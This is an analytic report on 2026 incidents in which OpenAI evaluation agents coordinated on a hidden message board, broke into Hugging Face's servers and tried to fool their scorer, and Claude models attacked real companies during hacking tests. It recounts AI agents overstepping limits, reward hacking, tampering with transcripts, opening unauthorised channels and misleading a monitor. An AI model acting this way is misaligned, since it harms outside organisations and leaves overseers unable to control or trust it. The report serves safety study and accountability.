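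### From a request for help to a break-in

On the evening of 8 July, an agent going by PHASEONE10841 left a note in the rebuilt store asking for ideas. After hours of work, it had concluded that its task was impossible because the weakness it had to use could never reveal the flag. OpenAI meant these agents to work in isolation, but one wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Three hours after PHASEONE10841's note, 53 of them had posted 1,188 messages.

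Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the hacking. They could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they got it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check this and disqualify anyone who had cheated. Most of what they did over the next few days was an attempt to deceive the scorer about how they got the flag.

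The agents organised their search for a way to cheat. A newer agent took over PHASEONE10841's notes and began assigning work. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget, and while it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents tried to swap the software they had to attack for an easier version, while others looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions or tamper with the marking. By 13 July, they still hadn't found a cheat that worked for everyone.

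This search led to the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found what OpenAI counted as 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent discovered a flaw that made Hugging Face's servers return private information. Hundreds of agents stopped their other work and joined in. At about 16:00 UTC, one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

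They ran commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging system. They also copied private datasets and moved some of the contents through public pages on Hugging Face's site.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but thinks some outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, before anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack.

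### OpenAI learns that it was the attacker

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and blamed an autonomous system of AI agents, but didn't know which model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

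Meanwhile, agents still at work inside OpenAI gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, a large group of linked machines, between 13 and 19 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found access keys that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to gain administrator access again. An alert that day finally prompted a full investigation.

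On 20 July, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them while cleaning up after an intrusion. Willison (2026) called this a favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July. It wrote that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally", which is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network. But Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack on its own servers and told the public.

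Once OpenAI knew, it could stop the agents, but only in stages. On 20 July, it blocked ExploitGym from running and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of research models, but they then found one more version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### What the outside investigators could examine

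OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

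The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. From these they estimated that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

These figures look reliable. The investigators could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them. They couldn't have done this earlier, because the transcripts from the first two visits covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, according to a check by OpenAI.

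Interpretations of the transcripts, such as a finding that some kind of reasoning was rare, are less reliable than counts of messages. Three people couldn't read that much text in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These agents made mistakes and often sided with the agent they were reading about. One summarised a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code without making clear that it was malicious. METR noticed no outright lies but couldn't rule them out.

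The sources also differ on the period the investigation covered. Forlini gives it as 7 to 13 July. According to METR, OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly everything the investigators read, including all but one transcript, dated from 7 July or later. Forlini's dates therefore describe what the investigation covered in practice. Neither period includes the first message boards in May or what the agents did to OpenAI's own network after 13 July.

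### What the agents were after

In its July statement, OpenAI wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. METR came to a different conclusion. It had its analysis agents go through the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and tag every motive they found:

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
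| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives often overlap, because records of old attempts might also show how the scorer behaved. But METR's conclusion fits the timeline better, because the agents already knew how to produce the answers by 11 July.

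OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack mainly as an attempt to steal solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, is closer to METR's version. It acknowledges that most agents already had the right flag and carried on because they thought it wouldn't be enough.

This suggests that the agents broke into Hugging Face on the chance of finding information about their evaluator, rather than to steal answers they knew were there. Many had no clear idea how the break-in would help. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned only that old logs might contain something new and that it had plenty of budget left.

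Some agents also gave up their own chances to help the others. To learn what the scorer did, an agent had to set up an experiment and then submit its task, which would end its run. Other experiments risked crashing the agent. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer, in one case on condition that the agent accept "permadeath". Another agent still had a very large budget and hesitated, but it concluded "Sacrifice rational" after deciding that its own prospects were close to nil.

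That is hard to reconcile with the survival instinct Russell described in Delhi, though it may not be much of a test, because the model itself remains intact when a run ends. It isn't simple reward-seeking either, since an agent that cared only about its own score would have let the others take the risks. But several of the volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag, so they had little to lose. One OpenAI researcher also noted that the company had trained agents to cooperate in some settings. They may have been cooperating here too, although nobody had assigned them partners.

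### How the agents reasoned about boundaries

In July it was still unclear whether the agents had understood what they were doing. Fortune (2026) reported that they weren't explicitly hacking and may not have thought of their work as cheating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

The transcripts support Carreira's claim that the agents showed caution. One agent realised that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and held back because of the "huge ethical risks", in METR's paraphrase, although it kept using its stolen credentials. But the agents don't seem to have been unaware that they were exceeding their task. METR found that they often wrote that the attack was out of scope, and it found none that concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that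 attacking outside systems was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents seem to have influenced each other a great deal. Only a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched found the message board. But of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because its instructions didn't allow it to harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead, though the other agent had no authority to give it.

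A few agents refused. METR describes one that saw others uploading malicious datasets, recognised that this was malicious and decided not to take part. OpenAI quotes others that left the board, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." It also mentions agents that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI doesn't say how many agents refused, and METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

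The limits they did observe were sometimes odd. An agent found that a system the group had broken into could send email, and considered writing politely to a researcher to ask for access to a dataset. It put the idea to the board first, and another agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. The first agent accepted the veto, and the group carried on breaking into servers. The models had evidently learnt some rules about how to treat people, but those rules did little to protect a company's computers.

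METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another asked itself whether it could notify anyone and answered, "No user." That was accurate, since it was working alone in a sandbox, but none of these agents looked for another way to report what was happening. Some reported problems to the message board instead.

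Very few wrote about hiding from humans either. They frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks, and at least 20% showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contain small faked entries, which seem to have been tests. In every case METR saw, the purpose was to fool the scorer. In METR's clearest examples of deceiving people, the agents targeted outsiders. One agent, for instance, labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics. This evidence is somewhat reassuring about the agents' intentions towards OpenAI, but it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol having read the transcripts honestly and well.

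### OpenAI's diagnosis

OpenAI blames reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. It traces the first three to training.

In one example of reward hacking, an agent had to recreate a software library. It could send inputs to a hidden copy of the original and see the outputs, but it wasn't supposed to see the code. The agent found a way to reach the hidden copy and pasted it into its answer. It considered whether this was allowed, then wrote, "We just need solve. Fine." The answer earned a high reward. In another case, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, which the site's interface didn't allow. It took administrator control of its machine, used it to change the time, and also earned a reward.

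When OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that this kind of probing had increased as training went on. The reward argument predicts this increase, and this time the evidence came from a company's ordinary training rather than an experiment designed to find it. It doesn't prove that the rewards caused the later attack, because OpenAI doesn't report a comparison with a similar model whose training had no such loopholes.

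The message boards seem to have a similar history. OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool, and it thinks the models generalised from this to leaving notes wherever another agent might find them. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat during the training run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The agents that set up the July board ran on a model that had been in training while the earlier board existed, so wiping the messages couldn't remove what the model had already learnt.

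Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of that gap may exist because agents that solve their tasks can finish and leave, which gives them less time to use the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when it let them reason for longer.

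OpenAI's summary describes these as difficult tasks "without a safe exit". An agent that correctly reported its task as broken would have scored no better than one that gave up, so it had good reason to keep trying. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should help if agents can tell a broken task from a very hard one. Otherwise, it may teach them to give up too easily, which is presumably what OpenAI's training for persistence was meant to prevent.

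OpenAI also blames itself for not using protections it already had. In early experiments after the incident, the instructions and software from its commercial products made models more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with the incident in mind, and an attack is much easier to catch once it has been studied.

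### From a security incident to misalignment

In its July statement, OpenAI called the episode a "security incident" in the title and an "unprecedented cyber incident" in the text. It mentioned the need for better alignment, but the main lesson it drew was that security and safety must keep pace with what models can do. By August, OpenAI was describing the models' actions as misaligned. It called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

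The change matters because the two descriptions call for different repairs. Fixing the package store is enough if the problem is a flaw there, but not if training produced agents that look for another flaw whenever they get stuck. OpenAI tried to fix the flaw on 5 and 6 July, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July, which favours the later description.

In its August technical report, OpenAI still called the attack an "outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long-running agents and bad influence from other agents. A break-in on this scale was unusual, but its individual elements had been appearing in training since May, and within two weeks outsiders were finding them on other people's websites.

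### The forum on a German wiki

On 4 September, Reuters reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the edits in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents had used the mostly inactive site as a private message board for about two months.

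Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, described agents that were working on some kind of web research benchmark with controlled access to the internet. They discovered that they could edit public wikis and used them to work on the benchmark together. Editing an open wiki is far less serious than breaking into a company, but these agents set up an unauthorised channel without a hacking assignment, which makes the Hugging Face board look less like a freak event.

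*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 9 September that the Nightingale group had found further sites where agents had posted messages or shared data without permission. The agents were "seemingly" OpenAI's, a fair qualification because the researchers were working from traces the agents had left in public. Von Arx's count soon reached 23 previously unreported sites, and she warned that nobody knew how many more there were. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said that OpenAI hadn't contacted him.

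In an update on 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other tests. It said it would keep notifying the owners of those services. It didn't mention the wikis in that update or in its August reports.

This strengthened the criticism that OpenAI had made the outside investigation too narrow. METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. They also left out OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI explained the dates to METR by saying that agents first gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. METR credits OpenAI with inviting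 the team back twice and handing over far more data than it had at first. But METR admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from allowing such investigations in future had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

OpenAI said the wiki activity didn't belong in a report about Hugging Face because it was unrelated, according to Reuters. The company said that it had acted in good faith by working with outside experts and had disclosed the relevant incidents. A spokesperson also denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress and whether this proved that disclosure rules should be mandatory.

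The answer is a reasonable defence of what went into the August reports, but it justifies the investigation's scope less convincingly, because the wiki was evidence on the question that METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine.

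## What did Anthropic's models do to three outside organisations?

OpenAI's admission on 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. It found that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during those tests, and that it had missed this at the time. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), came out on 30 July and mostly blamed a configuration mistake. Six weeks later, after experiments on the same models, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation.

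### A simulation with a live internet connection

All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises made by Irregular, an outside firm that builds hacking tests for Anthropic. As in OpenAI's test, the model had to break into a machine and retrieve a flag, this time within a fictional scenario. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could get online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag. The usual safeguards were off, but the models still had their safety training.

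Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. That is about one run in 23,500, but this rate is a poor measure of how often a model would attack an outsider if it had the chance, because Anthropic doesn't say in how many of those runs a model actually got online.

The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. It had identified the three incidents by 24 July and began notifying the victims on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it could reach at first had detected anything.

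### How each model treated a real target

In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company with the same name as a real one. It made no progress against the intended target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. In all four runs it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued anyway. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of data from a live service.

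Anthropic's July report called this the most serious impact of the three incidents but left out some of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, reports that in one run the model also downloaded every user's email address, took users' chat histories and deleted a user's account. The model stopped when the company's server no longer responded.

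Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, decided to reach its flag by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public store from which programmers install Python software. Early on, it reasoned that if the internet was real, this would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then concluded that the environment was staged, because it didn't recognise the certificates used to verify the websites it visited and because the date was in 2026. The certificates and the date were both genuine.

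Mythos 5 spent most of the run trying to open an account it could publish from. It needed a phone number and tried but failed to get money to pay for one. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then the package had run on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the firm's live database. The model mistook the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise. It was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

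The remaining incident involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Partway through, the exercise automatically shut down the model's target machine because 24 hours had passed. While looking for the machine, the model ended up on the internet, spent a long time testing whether what it had found was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system, which it mistook for part of another contestant's exercise. It stopped when it eventually concluded that the company was real and out of bounds.

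### A break-in without a break-out

Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems, but Anthropic describes no barrier that they had to defeat to leave their test environments. It is therefore inaccurate to say that they broke out, as some press accounts do. Anthropic says that the models went online through an open path and that none of them deliberately tried to escape. "Open" slightly overstates it, since Mythos 5 got online with credentials it had found during the exercise, and the research model went through the machines it was supposed to attack.

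OpenAI's agents did defeat a barrier, and hundreds of them worked together, whereas each Claude model worked alone. OpenAI's agents often wrote that attacking outsiders was out of scope, while the Claude models mostly argued that their targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic found its incidents through its own review, as it says, but it started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

### Anthropic's first explanation

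In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. On this view, the models were mistaken about where they were but did what the exercise asked, and none pursued a goal of its own.

This has some merit. The models were instructed to attack and told in the prompt that they could not reach anything outside the simulation. Realistic-looking targets are normal in such exercises, so a human contestant could have made the same mistake, at least for a while. A properly sealed environment would also have prevented all three incidents.

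The false belief that the company was fictional explains Opus 4.7's attack least well, because the model continued after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic said the model assumed the real company was part of the challenge. But Anthropic's report describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs, and doesn't explain why the model continued in the other two.

Anthropic also conceded in July that Mythos 5's efforts to publish its package fell short of ideal behaviour, regardless of what the model believed. The lack of an independent goal is only weak evidence against misalignment, because misalignment also covers an agent that pursues its assigned task by means its developers would never have approved. The reward argument predicts this kind of misalignment.

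### What happened when Anthropic re-ran the incidents

In September, Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. It now attributed their behaviour to two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to continue a task even when that could cause harm.

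The new assessment relied heavily on re-runs. Anthropic restarted each model from a chosen point in the original record, often after changing the evidence the model could see, and looked at what it did next.

With Mythos 5, the researchers first checked whether the model could tell a real system from a simulated one. They showed separate copies of it each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the real internet but rarely did while carrying out a plan.

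The researchers then strengthened the evidence that the target was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of re-runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. This result counts most strongly against the July explanation, because if a false belief had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely.

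Information about the machine changed Mythos 5's behaviour only when it left no doubt. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the machine was a live host on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. A reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope also helped, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. This drop is worrying for agents that work for days on instructions they received at the start.

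It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 knew it was being misleading. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers told it that no operator would read them, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for reading the model's internal activity also showed weak signs of doubts it hadn't stated. But Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and people can also convince themselves of something convenient without quite lying.

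Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, so the remaining question was whether it thought it had permission. When the researchers interrupted the attack to ask if it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that nobody had. More evidence that the company was real barely changed its behaviour. But a notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of re-runs in which the model engaged with the site from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was reading. A firm note from the operator cut the share to zero.

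Opus 4.7 mostly respected prohibitions when it encountered them, but it questioned whether it was authorised in only 1.5% of re-runs. A company shouldn't have to post a prohibition to be safe from the model.

The re-runs cast the most doubt on the good news in the July report, which was that the research model had decided to stop. It was the newest of the three models, and Anthropic had treated its decision as grounds for cautious optimism, while warning that three isolated, uncontrolled cases couldn't show that newer models behave better. When restarted from the point where it had originally stopped and given up to ten more actions, the research model stopped in only 5.5% of re-runs. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, it would have taken about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance that the model had stopped. If the model's decisions to continue depended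 on one another, it might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

### Training and the lack of a way out

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its biased reasoning and found no single cause. It did find milder versions during reinforcement learning, most commonly a model reasoning that it could break a rule because the tests wouldn't check for it. But these versions didn't become more frequent as training went on. That counts against the simplest form of the reward argument, that training steadily strengthens a bad habit.

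One possible cause is that many training tasks are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. In a small number of training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that a website was fake. It was right, but a model that learns this habit could cause real damage if it mistakes a real website for a fake one.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks that taught the model to respect limits, such as impossible tasks where it was rewarded for accepting failure. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. It later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on more tasks of this kind. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where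 lower is better, the copy averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the chosen version. The copy and the chosen version started from the same checkpoint, so this is fairly good evidence that the missing training mattered.

The models also had no good way to quit a broken exercise, a problem OpenAI identified in its own tests too. When Anthropic re-ran the research model with a command for ending a faulty task without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. But once it had begun debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

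### Further incidents

The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the original search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit because it could no longer complete the task. The quit command failed because of another configuration mistake. The model tried to quit seven more times, but between attempts it broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. It kept going until it had used up its allowance of text.

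Anthropic's operational explanation fits this incident better than the other three, since a working exit would probably have ended the run. Even here, the model never questioned in its reasoning whether it had permission to attack the machine.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model reviewing another model can be misled by its written reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, also built on a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning hidden, the monitor flagged about 50%.

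Another case came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In the worst run that AISI (2026) describes, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting it. AISI says this caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain these actions. Although the "one run in 23,500" figure comes from a different test, the AISI result suggests that it is a poor guide to what this model does once it is online.

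### The METR review

In July, Anthropic said it was discussing an outside review with METR, and by 9 September the two had signed an agreement. Under the agreement, METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees can share confidential information with METR. These terms are broader than METR's terms at OpenAI. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they would have ended in early November.

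METR doesn't appear to have published its conclusions. In late November, its list of updates included no report on the incidents, but the list is incomplete and omits, for example, METR's August report on Hugging Face. On 20 October, METR published a different review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed part of Anthropic's general risk report from August. The review used only that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

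The fullest account of the four incidents so far comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them. But Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, which concerns it most, so outsiders can check its interpretation of that incident.

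## Do these incidents amount to a loss of control?

The answer depends on who has to lose control and for how long. A company can lose control of its agents for a week without humanity losing control of AI, but people use "loss of control" for both.

### What people mean by the term

Russell usually has the larger event in mind. In the "loss-of-control transition" that Gardels reported, humanity as a whole loses control, and nothing in Russell's description suggests that people would get it back. The earlier transition he described, which concerns the time left to solve the control problem, puts people on course for a loss of control but isn't one itself. It could happen without any agent misbehaving.

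The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, considers loss of control at the level of one system and its operator. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) describe a hypothetical state in which a system strays so far outside its authorised limits that the operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert" the unwanted results. A single agent could meet this description, and they set no minimum duration. They wrote in February that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist.

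They also summarise a much broader definition, from a US Senate bill of September 2025. It covers a system that subverts a shutdown mechanism, acts against human instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that includes a coding agent that deletes a failing check, even if its user notices within a minute and restores the file. The definition catches many ordinary malfunctions, though it might be a sensible way to decide which incidents a government should look at.

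Two international groups reserve the phrase "loss of control" for something worse than what has happened so far. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 United Nations brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, calls the Hugging Face attack one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of "one possible route" to losing control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) likewise describes AI behaviour that undermines control as an early warning. More than 100 people contributed to that document, and Russell sits on its steering committee.

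None of these definitions requires a system to invent its own aims. In Russell's version the objective can come from training, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote him as tracing the danger to an AI system's "competence", not to malevolence. They also cite Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who distinguishes an active loss of control, in which the system undermines human control whether or not it means to, from a passive one, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. A company could lose control passively if it had one AI system approve another's work until no employee could say what either was doing. Casper and Mindermann note that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, and that people may struggle to verify this oversight.

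### Five tests

Taken together, the definitions suggest five things to check about an incident:

| Test | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Did they act against instructions? | Yes. The task allowed only one specified weakness | Partly. The exercises told them to attack, but nobody authorised attacks on real companies |
| Did they leave their bounds? | Yes, by exploiting flaws they found | They reached real systems, but through an open connection |
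| Did they go unnoticed? | OpenAI saw early signs but missed the break-in for nine days | Yes, in some cases for months |
| Did they resist correction? | They got out again after a repair, but nobody had told them to stop | No. One tried to quit and couldn't |
| Could people still stop them? | Yes, once OpenAI knew, though it took until 29 July to finish | Yes, but the runs had ended before anyone looked |

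Under the Senate bill's definition, disobedience alone counts as a loss of control. The other definitions depend much more on detection, correction and shutdown, and the OpenAI evidence on those points is harder to interpret than it appears in the table.

OpenAI's repair in early July closed one flaw, and agents soon got out through another. That correction failed, but it's a stretch to say the agents resisted it, because they had only just started their runs and had no access of their own to defend.

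A better opportunity to see resistance came on 13 July, when Hugging Face locked out the last of the attackers. METR describes how three agents reacted. One saw that a token had expired, considered making a new one, and decided to wait. Another took an error message to mean that the server was overloaded, and also decided to wait. The third posted on the message board that its credential no longer worked. None of them seems to have realised that a person had shut it out. Their reactions are mildly reassuring, but they are weak evidence of what an agent would do if it knew that someone was trying to stop it.

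The events of 19 July are more troubling, because agents regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI points out that agents able to do this don't need to keep a hidden program running in the system. No agent had to avoid shutdown, because the access remained after the agents that first gained it had stopped running. To cut off that access, someone would have had to find the keys as well as end every run.

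There is fairly good evidence that people could stop the agents. After the mass stoppage early on 12 July, which included all the main coordinators, activity against Hugging Face fell sharply and the group didn't recover. METR thinks the lack of useful results also contributed to the drop. Still, anyone at OpenAI who had known about the attack could probably have crippled it by ending those runs.

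OpenAI had trouble stopping the agents cleanly. On 20 July, its responders had to disable 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI's planned repairs include a company-wide tool for finding and halting evaluation runs "quickly and conclusively". It should have had such a basic tool before it ran tens of thousands of agents.

The records people would use to notice a problem may also be unreliable. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. But some of the transcripts METR received contained faked entries, and METR couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones. Both can be true if the monitors read a different record from the one METR got, or if OpenAI's review missed some cases.

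### The case against calling the agents "rogue"

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and obscures important issues. The article still treats the incidents as serious. It criticises OpenAI for not disclosing its agents' use of the German wiki, and reports that agents there posed as an administrator by registering a nearly identical name with one Cyrillic letter.

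Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said of the agent in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." On this reading, the problem was that a company ran a dangerous test carelessly.

The best evidence that OpenAI had control and didn't use it is that its own staff connected the agents' package store to the internet, and in June looked into an alert and let the run continue. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have cut its test environment off from the outside world. Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, said the environment appeared to be neither well sandboxed nor well monitored.

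OpenAI can't easily claim that the Hugging Face attack was a surprise. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which the research group Epoch AI published the day after OpenAI's admission, argues that earlier tests had already shown models to be capable of this kind of attack. Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over simulated company networks, in attacks that the UK's AISI estimated would take human experts several working days. GPT-5.6 Sol had also found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The Hugging Face attack needed at least three such flaws, which was well within the abilities the models had demonstrated.

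Epoch AI distinguishes a model's ability to attack from its choice to do so. A hacking benchmark measures whether a model can break in when asked, but provides almost no evidence about whether it will break in when its instructions forbid it. There had also been a hint of what a model might choose to do. Epoch AI mentions one that tried to get into an evaluation's own infrastructure after AISI accidentally gave it an impossible challenge. A single case wouldn't have justified a confident forecast, but the model faced an impossible task and looked for another way in, just as happened at OpenAI.

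I think carelessness explains much of what happened, but not all of it. Woodward spoke before METR reported that the agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, so we now know that the agents didn't simply do what OpenAI asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, had already made this objection, telling Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. He accepts the word "rogue" for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it implies that the model developed malicious goals.

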